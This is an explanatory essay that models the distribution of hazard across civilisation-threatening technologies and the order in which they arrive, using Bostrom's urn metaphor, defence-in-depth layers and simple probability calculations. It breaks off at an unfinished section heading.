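# How difficulty is distributed across technologies that could threaten humanity

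## Technologies as draws from an urn, and what "difficulty" means

Nuclear weapons could threaten humanity as a whole, and researchers who study catastrophic risk also worry about engineered pathogens, advanced artificial intelligence and inventions that nobody has thought of yet. Such technologies may differ greatly in how hard they are to survive. A civilisation might live with one for centuries but be destroyed by another within a few years. It therefore matters whether most dangerous technologies are manageable, with a few terrible exceptions, or nearly all are terrible. The order in which they arrive also matters, since a civilisation that meets mild dangers early may get some warning. Nobody can list the technologies of the future, so the small literature on the subject uses simple probability models, most of which start from the picture of an urn full of balls.

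### The urn and the vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compared human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Nobody can put a ball back once it has been drawn. White balls are beneficial. Grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed blessings, and Bostrom and van der Merwe add in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021) that their net effect is hard to estimate. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white balls, some grey ones and, so far, no black one, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care.

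Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual history called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Real nuclear weapons turned out to need material that is very difficult and expensive to produce, but Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a few common objects. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret further. A government ban on nuclear physics would have set people guessing at the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the answer on their own. Confiscating the ingredients would have failed because they were everywhere. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under harsh surveillance, without many of the materials modern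 life depends on. In the pessimistic version, order collapses and the fighting stops only when society is too broken to make more bombs.

Informally, the vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom states it more carefully. If technology keeps advancing, he predicts, humanity will eventually acquire a set of capabilities that makes it extremely likely that civilisation will be devastated, unless it moves far enough away from the present world order.

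Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and describes it by three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone abhors. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance, so it has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives are diverse: many actors pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

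The formal wording of the hypothesis is broader than the urn metaphor because it refers to a set of capabilities, while each ball in the urn is a single technology. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that the formal version could be true even if no single invention destroys its inventors, because an accumulation of white and grey balls could make a civilisation so fragile that it collapses.

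Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. He regards the two as ends of a continuum. Most of the interesting possibilities lie between them, in worlds where some dangerous technologies are survivable and others are not.

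Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world economic output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll would be more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world output fell by an estimated 15% or less. Still, devastation in this sense can fall far short of extinction. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a loss of 15% means roughly 1.2 billion deaths and 7 billion survivors, which is about the population of the world in 2011.

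Bostrom set the bar low because he wanted to know when drastic surveillance or global government would be justified, and a catastrophe far short of extinction might be enough to justify them. A technology could therefore confirm the vulnerable world hypothesis and still leave civilisation able to rebuild. He also names a stricter variant that concerns only existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects. He had made the same distinction in *Existential risks* (2002), where he contrasted terminal risks with "endurable" ones such as a conventional world war, which would be horrible but from which humanity could eventually recover.

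Bostrom's types of vulnerability amount to different reasons why a technology can be hard to manage. In Type-1 ("easy nukes"), so many people can cause mass destruction that some of them will. In Type-2a ("safe first strike"), only a few powerful actors can do the damage, but they have strong incentives to do it, for example because whichever state attacks first will survive. In Type-2b ("worse global warming"), a great many people each gain from a slightly harmful action, and the harms add up. In Type-0 ("surprising strangelets", after an imagined physics experiment that destroys the planet), well-meaning people go ahead with a technology because they have misjudged its hidden risk.

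### Discovery, management and severity

To call a technology "difficult" can mean at least two things, and a third quantity often gets mixed up with both.

*Difficulty of discovery* is how much knowledge, effort and money it takes to obtain a technology. It affects when the technology arrives and who gets it first.

*Difficulty of management* is how hard it is for a civilisation to survive a technology once it is available. We measure it by the *hazard*, the probability that the technology then destroys or permanently cripples civilisation. This is a stricter test than Bostrom's devastation.

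*Severity* is how much damage follows if things do go wrong.

A technology can be very hard to discover but so easy to misuse once understood that it is almost impossible to manage. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains. Fire would be unknown there, and the inhabitants would need to learn a good deal of chemistry before they suspected it was possible. Once they understood it, anyone could start a blaze that spread across the sands and consumed everything in its path.

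Real nuclear weapons were also hard to discover. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, puts the cost of the American bomb project at about $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five fiscal years, with spending in the peak year reaching 0.4% of the country's gross domestic product. The final cost, $2.2 billion in the money of the time, was about fifteen times the original estimate. The project was expensive because the only known routes to a bomb were expensive, not because of the energy a bomb releases. Nielsen calculates that electricity equal to a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000. In 1933, nobody could have been sure that every known route to a bomb would be so expensive.

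How hard nuclear weapons are to manage is much less certain. *World nuclear forces*, the yearly count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists only nine nuclear-armed states, with about 12,187 weapons between them at the start of 2026. Bostrom adds that no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but scholars disagree about how much of that was luck. Bostrom classes the bomb as a grey ball. Its hazard is evidently below 100%, but how far below is disputed.

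Estimates of the severity of a nuclear war are very high and very uncertain. Modelling by Xia and colleagues, reported in the review *Extinction of the human species* (2025), suggests that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States, mostly because smoke would block sunlight and crops would fail. Reisner and colleagues expect less soot and milder effects. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds the larger uncertainties in the fires and their emissions, and in how ecosystems and societies would respond, with errors accumulating at each step of the causal chain. Even the lower of Xia's two figures is well above Bostrom's 15% threshold, but *Extinction of the human species* considers it unlikely that a nuclear war would directly cause extinction.

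The difficulties are quite different for "easy nukes." One physicist's insight would be enough to discover them, and before long any inventive science student could repeat the discovery. A single incident would destroy one city, which is less severe than a war between superpowers. But management would be hopeless, because so many people could want to cause such an incident. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8.3 billion. A few hundred of them, acting separately, would be enough to ruin civilisation. The explosions need be no larger than those of existing nuclear weapons, so nearly all of the added danger comes from the number of people who could cause them.

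The hazard also depends on how much damage each incident does. Bostrom also compares two technologies that a semi-skilled team of five would need a year of work to use. If the result is one small nuclear device, most cities would probably escape, and the case might not count as a civilisational vulnerability. If the result is a disease that can kill billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation to fall within a few years.

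A technology's hazard can be roughly estimated by multiplying the chance that a disaster happens by the chance that civilisation never recovers from it. To use invented figures, if an all-out nuclear war has a 30% chance of happening, and such a war has a 5% chance of ending or permanently crippling civilisation, then it contributes 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% to the hazard of nuclear weapons. With "easy nukes" the factors might be 95% and 60%, which gives 57%. A technology that could kill billions can therefore still have a low hazard if disaster is unlikely or recovery is likely.

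A technology's hazard also depends on the world in which it appears. Nielsen says he once thought that physics and a civilisation's level of technology determined whether simple recipes for mass destruction exist, but then found this too simple. For instance, whether a microbe causes a pandemic depends on the immune systems of those exposed to it. The same invention could be far more hazardous in Bostrom's semi-anarchic condition than in a well-governed world.

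### Distributions, priors and independence

A *probability distribution* is a list of the values that an uncertain quantity might take, with a probability for each. For a fair die, it is the numbers one to six, each with a probability of one sixth. The *distribution of difficulty* is the share of dangerous technologies at each level of hazard. In a hypothetical example, seven in ten dangerous technologies are moderate risks, with a hazard of 10%, and the other three are extreme risks, with a hazard of 80%.

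Nobody knows the real shares, so anyone reasoning about them has to start from a *prior*, meaning the probabilities they give to the hypotheses before they count the evidence in question. Bostrom gives an example, though it concerns severity and not hazard. Suppose that a new technology makes it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people. He suggests treating it as roughly equally likely that the number they could kill is one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive, which gives each possibility 20%. The middle value is a hundred million deaths, but the average is about 1.9 billion, and nearly nine tenths of that average comes from the case in which everyone dies. This prior is a judgement made in ignorance, and someone who spread the probability differently would get a very different average.

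Bostrom uses the same style of reasoning to claim that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by perhaps 5% or 10%, far less than half. He does not show the arithmetic, but it can be reconstructed. Suppose the number of destructive people needed to devastate civilisation is between one and a million, with equal probability for each factor of ten, and the residual contains a million people. Devastation is then certain. Halving the residual prevents it only if more than 500,000 people are needed. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a factor of ten, and the range spans six factors of ten, so the risk falls by 0.3 ÷ 6, or 5%. If the range and the residual both stop at a thousand, the same calculation gives 10%.

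Two events are *independent* when learning the outcome of one does not change the probability of the other, as with two tosses of a fair coin. The probability that both happen is then the product of their probabilities. If two technologies each have a hazard of 10% and the outcomes are independent, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

Independence between draws is a strong assumption for technology. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that under independence no invention could make a later one safer, which is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's view that civilisation might leave its semi-anarchic condition. Bostrom concedes that the urn metaphor has important limitations.

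Even if the draws themselves are independent, only someone who already knows what the urn contains can treat them that way. For anyone else, each ball is evidence about the rest. A long run of white and grey balls makes it more likely that the urn has few black ones, and so lowers the probability that the next ball is black.

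## How the spread of difficulty affects the chance of survival

### When only the average counts

Suppose someone does know what the urn contains. They cannot tell which technology comes next, but they know the share of technologies at each level of hazard, and each draw is independent of the others. To find the chance of surviving one draw, they weight each level's survival probability by its share, and the result is one minus the mean hazard. A civilisation that makes *n* draws has to survive every one of them, so

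chance of surviving *n* draws = (1 − mean hazard)^*n*

The mean hazard is the only feature of the distribution that enters the formula for survival. For example, every technology in one urn might have a hazard of 5%, while in another urn 90% of technologies are harmless and 10% have a hazard of 50%. The mean is 5% in both urns, so the chance of surviving ten draws is 0.95^10, or about 60%, for either one.

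Counting the cases for the mixed urn confirms this. There is a 35% chance that ten draws contain no dangerous technology, in which case survival is certain. There is a 39% chance that they contain exactly one, which a civilisation survives half the time, adding 19 percentage points to the chance of survival. The cases with two or more add another 6, for a total of 60%. The spread does change how the risk is distributed among civilisations, because all of them run the same risk with the uniform urn, while about a third are never in danger with the mixed urn.

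Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, work out a special case while asking how many civilisations in the universe last a long time. They assume *N* independent threats, and for each threat they treat every survival rate from zero to 100% as equally likely. The average rate is one half, so the chance of surviving all the threats is 1/2^*N*, or about 3% for five threats. Tossing a coin at each threat would give the same answer. (They go on to adjust this figure for the fact that humanity finds itself early in its possible history.)

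The formula assumes an urn so large that taking one ball out hardly changes the rest. If there are only ten balls and a civilisation will eventually draw them all, the spread does affect survival. With nine harmless balls and one that has a 50% chance of destroying the civilisation, the chance of survival is 50%, not 60%, because the civilisation is certain to draw the bad ball. Bostrom's picture is closer to this case, since he expects that continued research would eventually reach any black ball in the urn.

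### Which technologies supply the danger

The spread also determines which technologies the danger comes from. Here is an invented mix, with a mean hazard of 4.2%:

| Share of technologies | Hazard | Contribution to the mean | Share of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 0.8 points | 19% |
| 18% | 10% | 1.8 points | 43% |
| 2% | 80% | 1.6 points | 38% |

The last column also gives the probability that, if a technology destroys the civilisation, it comes from that row. Extreme risks are eight times as hazardous as moderate ones here, but moderate ones are nine times as common, so they account for slightly more of the danger. Extreme risks would account for over half of it only if they made up a little more than 3% of technologies.

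The hazard of a typical technology is a poor guide to the total risk. In this mix, four technologies in five have a hazard of 1%, but the chance of surviving fifty draws is only 12% because the rest are much more hazardous. If every technology had a hazard of 1%, the chance would be 61%.

### Three layers of defence

Why would hazards differ by a factor of eighty, or more? Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), offer a useful way to think about it. They describe three layers that a threat must get through before it causes extinction. *Prevention* keeps a catastrophe from starting. *Response* keeps it from growing to a global scale. *Resilience* keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing a long-term recovery. If the probabilities of failure are *c*, *g* and *e*, the probability of extinction is

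*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Each probability is conditional on the earlier layers having failed, so they can be multiplied even if the layers are related. The hazard here also includes permanent crippling, so its last factor is somewhat larger than *e*.

If terrorists released an engineered virus, prevention would fail because a small group wants to do harm, response would fail because the disease spreads by itself, and resilience would fail because people carry it wherever they live. Many terrible threats would get past prevention and response but not resilience. In the interview *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Cotton-Barratt points out that a disease that kills 10% of the people it infects cannot directly kill more than 10% of humanity, even if everyone catches it. He adds that the resulting breakdown might still leave humanity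 exposed to something else. He finds it plausible that the chance of going from a collapsed civilisation to extinction is above 10%, but also that it is below 0.1%.

Multiplying three such factors can produce an enormous range. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer's failure probability is independent and equally likely to be 1%, 10% or practically 100%. The 27 equally likely combinations give hazards from one in a million to near certainty. The median hazard is 0.1%, but the mean is 5.1%. Rare extreme risks dominate here, unlike in the earlier mix, because 73% of the mean comes from the single combination in which all three layers are almost certain to fail.

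The survival formula needs the ordinary mean of such a range, even if that mean is unrepresentative of most technologies. The geometric mean, which treats every factor of ten alike, is 0.1% here, but it can't be used as the probability of a single event. A critic shows why in the discussion of *Dissolving AI risk*, an essay about multiplying uncertain factors. If there is a 99% chance that disaster is certain and a 1% chance that it is impossible, the geometric mean is zero, while the ordinary mean is 99%.

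The layers may also be weak together, for instance if bad government undermines all three. In the extreme version of the example above, all three layers are equally weak or equally strong against each technology, and the mean hazard rises from 5.1% to 33%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave interactions between layers out of their calculation, though they give examples of both harmful and helpful ones. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment, but they might also hinder terrorists.

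### When hazards share an unknown cause

So far the urn's contents have been known. Suppose instead that every hazard depends on something nobody has measured, such as how competent the civilisation is. With equal chances, either all its technologies have a hazard of 1% or all have a hazard of 9%. The mean is still 5%, but the chance of survival is different:

| Draws | Independent hazards, mean 5% | All 1% or all 9% |
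|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 65% |
| 50 | 8% | 31% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 18% |

A competent civilisation has a 61% chance of surviving fifty draws and an incompetent one has a 0.9% chance, for an average of 31%. With independent draws, the chance is 8%. Being competent raises that by 53 percentage points, while being incompetent lowers it by only 7, because it was already so low. Over a single draw the gain and the loss are equal, so the average exceeds the figure for independent draws only when there are repeated draws.

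The same effect occurs in studies of patients. *Generic solution of the heterogeneity-induced competing risk problem in survival analysis* (2013) describes how people with hidden high risks drop out of a group early, so the group's hazard changes over time even though each individual's is constant. Among many civilisations of the two kinds above, the survivors' average hazard would fall from 5% to 3.4% after ten draws and 1.1% after fifty, without any civilisation becoming safer.

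The essay *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* applies this to the common practice of extending an expert's one-year estimate over a century as if each year were a toss of the same coin. At 5% a year, this method gives a 0.6% chance of avoiding nuclear war for a hundred years. If the 5% is only a best guess at an unknown rate, the essay's model gives 17%, because decades of peace would be a reason to lower the guess. The 5% is deliberately high. With inputs described in the essay as more realistic, treating the rate as uncertain raises the chance of avoiding war from 24% to 43%.

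One case has an exact formula. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result by Sozou, who was studying why people and animals discount delayed rewards. If the hazard per unit of time is constant but unknown, and larger values are exponentially less likely, then the chance of surviving to time *t* is 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* is the mean hazard. With *k* at 5% and *t* at 100, the chance of survival is also 17%.

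Not knowing how many dangerous technologies there are has a similar effect. Gerig and colleagues consider a case in which each additional threat makes the total number less likely by a constant factor. Suppose a civilisation has a 50% chance of surviving each threat. If there are certainly four threats, its chance of surviving them all is 6%. If four is only the average of the distribution, its chance is 33%, largely because there is a 20% chance that no threat exists.

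The simple formula therefore still works within each possible world, using that world's own mean. Uncertainty about the mean raises the chance of survival over many draws, because it does not average out as the differences between technologies within one world do.

How far real hazards share a cause is a matter of judgement. Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition would be one such cause, since weak policing and weak global governance make many different technologies harder to manage. *Extinction of the human species* similarly argues that a civilisation that deals well with lesser catastrophes will be better prepared for extinction-level ones, because it will have the resources, coordination and foresight. *No Place to Hide?* examines which parts of the world could best withstand seven kinds of catastrophe, from nuclear war to geomagnetic storms. Good governance, self-sufficiency and isolation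 help against many of them, but no place is resilient to all seven, and the study finds that many of the protective factors conflict with each other.

*A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* treats the uncertainties about different risks as independent. A commenter objects that many of them apply to several risks, such as uncertainty about the chance of recovery after a collapse. The author thinks that independence will often hold, and that uncertainty about an AI catastrophe probably has little to do with uncertainty about pandemics. Both can be partly right, because the chance of recovery matters to almost any threat that leaves survivors, while the technical difficulty of preventing a disaster may be specific to each technology. Real hazards are then probably correlated, but imperfectly, and the chance of survival would lie between the two columns of the table.

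Dependence between catastrophes makes things worse when one weakens the defences against the next. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two in quick succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. Their small-scale example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two aircraft collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes there, and the congestion prevented the usual separation between taxiing and take-off. In such cases the first disaster raises the hazard of the second, so the mean goes up.

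### Where protective effort counts most

For any one technology, halving the probability at any of the three layers halves the risk, so effort should go to whichever is cheapest to halve. The first measures at each layer tend to be the cheapest, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading the budget over all three if it is large enough.

They make an exception for a layer that is almost certain to fail. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, little can keep the damage from becoming global, so they would put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food. In the interview with Koehler and colleagues, Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with five ten-sided dice that must all show a one to avoid disaster. If a great effort makes any number from one to five safe on one die, the chance of disaster falls only from 99.999% to 99.995%.

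Comparing technologies requires some assumption about what effort can achieve. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) assumes that a unit of effort changes the odds of an outcome by the same factor whatever the starting odds, which shifts middling probabilities the most. In the invented mix of 1%, 10% and 80% hazards, halving the odds of disaster for every technology would lower the hazards to about 0.5%, 5% and 67%. The chance of surviving fifty draws would rise from 12% to 26%. The moderate (10%) risks would account for 56% of the fall in the mean hazard. The extreme (80%) risks would account for only 18% of the fall, although they supplied 38% of the original mean hazard. This is a reason not to focus only on the most dangerous technologies.

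The comparison changes when a civilisation knows that it will face a particular extreme risk and can cut hazards by the same number of percentage points. *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* shows that the same cut multiplies the overall chance of survival by more when the risk is larger. Cutting an 80% hazard by one point raises the chance of surviving it from 20% to 21%, a relative gain of one twentieth. Cutting a 10% hazard by one point raises the chance from 90% to 91%, a relative gain of only one ninetieth.

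The value of removing one danger also depends on the others. Eliminating a technology with a 10% hazard adds nine percentage points to a civilisation's chance of survival if it has a 90% chance of surviving everything else, but only one point if that chance is 10%. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) finds a related interdependence in cost-benefit analysis, where averting all of several catastrophes may not be worth the cost even if averting each one in isolation would be.

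Forethought shows that effort has less effect, on average, if a shared cause may already have settled the outcome, as when a town council will follow a mayor whose mind is made up. In the example with hazards of 1% or 9%, a small effort has about 40% less expected effect on the chance of surviving fifty draws if the hazard is unknown than if that chance is known to be 31%. Nearly all the remaining benefit comes from the possibility that the civilisation is competent and the hazard is 1%. This assumes that effort shifts the odds equally in both cases, which Forethought admits may not hold.

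If weak institutions raise every hazard, improving them can be worth more than removing any single technology. A civilisation facing fifty hazards, each with a 9% chance of destroying it, has a 0.9% chance of survival. Eliminating one hazard raises that to 0.98%, while cutting each to 8% raises it to 1.5%. Neither figure accounts for cost, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether additional effort does more good against particular risks, clusters of risks or the conditions behind them all.

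## Whether moderate risks arrive before extreme ones

If a civilisation will eventually face every dangerous technology, and the outcomes are independent, the order doesn't affect its chance of surviving them all. With invented hazards of 10% for each of nine moderate risks and 80% for one extreme risk, that chance is 0.9^9 × 0.2, or 7.7%. The order does affect how long a civilisation is likely to last. If the extreme risk comes first, 80% of civilisations don't survive their first dangerous technology, while if it comes last, 39% survive long enough to face it.

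Order also affects survival if civilisations learn from experience. Suppose each moderate risk that a civilisation survives cuts the hazard of the extreme one by a tenth. The chance of surviving all ten risks is still 7.7% if the extreme one comes first, but 27% if it comes last. Anyone who hopes humanity can practise on moderate risks therefore needs some reason to think they come early.

### A random order

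Suppose an urn holds *m* moderate and *e* extreme risks, and every order is equally likely. Harmless technologies may arrive in between, but they do not affect which dangerous one comes first. Each of the *m* + *e* dangerous technologies has the same chance of being the earliest, so

chance that the first dangerous technology is extreme = *e*/(*m* + *e*)

To find how many moderate risks come before the first extreme one, take a single moderate risk and compare it with the *e* extreme ones. Each of these *e* + 1 technologies is equally likely to be the earliest of the group, so the moderate one precedes all the extreme ones with probability 1/(*e* + 1). Adding this up over all the moderate risks gives

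expected number of moderate risks before the first extreme one = *m*/(*e* + 1)

Here are three illustrative urns with the same ratio of nine to one:

| Urn | Chance that the first dangerous technology is extreme | Moderate risks expected before the first extreme one |
|---|---|---|
| 9 moderate, 1 extreme | 10% | 4.5 |
| 18 moderate, 2 extreme | 10% | 6 |
| Unlimited, 10% extreme | 10% | 9 |

The last column differs because the small urn holds only nine moderate risks, so no run of them can be longer than nine. In the unlimited urn, 35% of runs contain ten or more moderate risks, which raises the average, although slightly more than half contain six or fewer.

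If technologies arrive in random order, the claim that moderate risks come first is weak. The first dangerous technology has a 90% chance of being moderate only because 90% of the risks in the urn are moderate. In the smallest urn, which holds nine moderate risks and one extreme one, any particular moderate risk is as likely to come after the extreme one as before it, and the chance that all nine come before it is only 10%.

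Uncertainty about the ratio can greatly change how many moderate risks we should expect before an extreme one. If the extreme share of an unlimited urn is known to be 10%, the expected number is 9. If the share is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the first dangerous technology still has a 10% chance of being extreme, but the expected number rises to about 52, nearly all of it from the 1% case.

### When moderate risks are sometimes fatal

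The calculation so far assumes that every civilisation survives long enough to reach its extreme risk. Suppose instead that each moderate risk in the unlimited urn has a 10% chance of destroying the civilisation. Each dangerous draw then has a 10% chance of being extreme, a 9% chance of being a moderate risk that destroys the civilisation, and an 81% chance of being a moderate risk that it survives. If it survives, it draws again under the same odds. The chance that it ever reaches an extreme risk is therefore 10/(10 + 9), or 53%.

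The civilisations that get there have survived 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3, moderate risks on average. This is less than half the earlier figure of nine, because a long run of moderate risks is more likely to include a fatal one. The result depends heavily on the hazard chosen:

| Hazard of each moderate risk | Chance of reaching an extreme risk | Moderate risks survived by those that reach one |
|---|---|---|
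| 0% | 100% | 9 |
| 1% | 92% | 8.2 |
| 10% | 53% | 4.3 |
| 30% | 27% | 1.7 |

If the urn holds only nine moderate risks and one extreme one, and the moderate hazard is 10%, the chance of reaching the extreme risk is 65%. When it is reached, an average of 3.6 moderate risks have come first.

Moderate risks also destroy some civilisations before they meet an extreme one, which makes early warning rarer among those that do meet one. In the unlimited urn, 10% of all civilisations meet an extreme risk first. Among those that ever meet an extreme risk, the figure is 19%, because moderate risks destroyed many of the civilisations that would have met one later. If extreme risks have a hazard of 80%, a moderate risk destroys 47% of civilisations before they reach an extreme one, their first extreme risk destroys another 42%, and the remaining 11% survive that first extreme risk.

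Shovelain and Turchin (2018) argue in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* that smaller catastrophes could come first and halt technological progress before larger ones become possible. They count a catastrophe as smaller if it stops progress for a considerable time without causing extinction, whether or not civilisation later rebuilds. They cite an estimate by W. Wells that such events are two to three times as probable as larger ones. If both kinds occurred at random in that ratio, the first catastrophe would be a smaller one 67% to 75% of the time.

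The equations in the paper do not distinguish between degrees of severity, so the argument about order depends mainly on Wells's ratio. A permanent halt to progress would count as crippling civilisation, so the hazard already includes it. A temporary halt would postpone the remaining draws without necessarily changing their order. Shovelain and Turchin add that if the number of people able to cause a catastrophe grows very quickly, several smaller catastrophes could happen at once and amount to a global one.

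### When extreme risks need more knowledge

If some technologies are easier to reach than others, scientists will tend to discover the easier ones first. The essay *The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument* compares scientists to foragers at a new camp, who use up the food nearby before they travel further. If the most hazardous technologies are generally the hardest to reach, moderate risks will tend to arrive before extreme ones.

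In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) draws a curve on which destructive power increases as humanity understands the world more deeply. He puts the pesticide DDT, climate change and CFCs (the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer) low on the curve, nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics higher, and tools that would make deadly viruses easy to discover and create higher still. In earlier notes, he says the Hiroshima bomb would once have seemed absurd. Its designers needed relativity, particle physics and an understanding of branching processes to see that two inert pieces of material, each small enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city if brought together fast enough. These examples make the order plausible, but they are few, and Nielsen describes his curves as intuition pumps, not rigorous models.

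MichaelDickens (2020), in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, finds a similar pattern in the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, where more recently recognised risks tend to look worse. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. Technologies that nobody has thought of yet might therefore be even more dangerous.

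MichaelDickens also considers the rival explanation that people overestimate the risks they understand least and lower their estimates as they learn more. He does not find this compelling, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once, but he is no more than 50% confident in his own argument. Future technologies could also look worse than past ones even if the order were random. When a technology has existed for decades without destroying civilisation, that is a reason to lower estimates of its hazard, and future technologies have no such record.

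A simple model shows how much a difference in timing would matter. Suppose the arrival dates of a moderate and an extreme technology are independent and follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve, with the same standard deviation. (About two thirds of outcomes lie within one standard deviation of the mean.) On average, the extreme technology arrives *d* standard deviations later. The gap between the two dates is then also normally distributed, with a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two dates add up. The extreme technology comes first whenever the gap is negative, so

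chance that the extreme technology comes first = Φ(−*d*/√2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one falls below *x*. The extreme technology has a 24% chance of arriving first if *d* = 1 and an 8% chance if *d* = 2. For example, *d* = 1 if the moderate technology is expected around 2060 and the extreme one around 2090, each with a standard deviation of 30 years.

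The same method applies to an illustrative urn with nine moderate risks and one extreme risk, again ignoring the chance that a moderate risk proves fatal:

| Average arrival of the extreme risk | Chance it precedes a given moderate risk | Chance it precedes all nine | Moderate risks expected before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation earlier | 76% | 34% | 2.2 |
| Same time | 50% | 10% | 4.5 |
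| 1 standard deviation later | 24% | 1.5% | 6.8 |
| 2 standard deviations later | 8% | 0.1% | 8.3 |

The second row matches the random urn. Delaying the extreme risk by one standard deviation roughly halves its chance of arriving before any given moderate one, but cuts its chance of arriving first to less than a sixth of what it was, because it has to arrive before all nine others.

### When dangerous technologies are easy to make

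The foragers' order ranks technologies by how hard they are to discover. It puts moderate risks first only if the technologies that are hardest to obtain are also the hardest to manage. Bostrom's imaginary "easy nukes" are a counterexample, because they are simple enough for almost anyone to build and therefore likely to be discovered early. If many technologies are like this, many extreme risks could arrive early.

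History gives some support to the idea that technologies that are easy to make are hard to control. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* reviews attempts to ban or restrict technologies, from margarine to nuclear weapons, and finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap facilities that are hard to monitor. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly by restricting access to materials and key components. American export controls on encryption largely failed in the 1990s because code is easy to move. However, most of the technologies in the review could not threaten civilisation, and restriction is only one way to survive a technology that could.

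Many tools that are easy to make can kill, but not on a large enough scale to be an extreme risk. For an extreme risk to arrive early, a technology would have to be destructive enough to threaten civilisation yet require only simple ingredients and little knowledge. No technology in the historical record is known to have met these conditions.

A technology can also be hard to discover, and so arrive later, because it requires expensive materials or advanced knowledge. Expensive materials continue to restrict a technology after its invention, as they have with nuclear weapons, but the need for advanced knowledge protects much less once that knowledge has spread. In *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, Nielsen (2023) calls technologies "recipes for ruin" if they threaten civilisation and are trivial to make for anyone with the right knowledge. One example is the fire on his imaginary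 planet of magnesium sand, which would arrive late but then be nearly impossible to control.

Some extreme risks might therefore arrive unusually early and others unusually late. Suppose the one extreme risk in the urn of ten is equally likely to be of either kind. If it is easy to make and needs little knowledge, it arrives on average one standard deviation before the moderate risks. If it is a recipe for ruin that needs advanced science, it arrives on average two standard deviations after them. Overall, it arrives half a standard deviation after them on average, but it has a 17% chance of preceding all nine, compared with 10% under random order. Showing that extreme risks arrive later on average thus does not show that one is unlikely to come first.

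Humanity has apparently met no extreme risk yet, which is evidence mainly against the early kind. In the example, by the average arrival date of the moderate risks, an early extreme risk would have arrived with a probability of 84%, and a late one with a probability of only 2%. If a civilisation reaches that date and none has arrived, the probability that the urn's extreme risk is early falls from 50% to 14%, and the probability that it is late rises to 86%. This calculation ignores the complication that only survivors can look back. *A toy model for technological existential risk* (RobertHarling, 2020) similarly points out that if the black balls lie further down the urn, drawing none near the top reveals little about them.

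Some people argue that if nuclear explosions were trivial to cause, one would have happened by accident and humanity would not be here. Nielsen compares this with the argument that ice-nine, the fictional ice in Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches, would have formed by chance long ago if it were easily possible. Such reasoning has some force against dangers that could easily arise in nature. Sandberg mentions, for example, that a uranium deposit in Gabon once sustained a fission chain reaction without human help. But even billions of years of random mixing would produce only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules, while someone who understood water well could search for the dangerous ones. Chance has also led to disasters, and Nielsen gives the example of photosynthesis, which filled the atmosphere with oxygen about 2.4 billion years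 ago and suffocated most organisms then alive.

### What could keep or change the order

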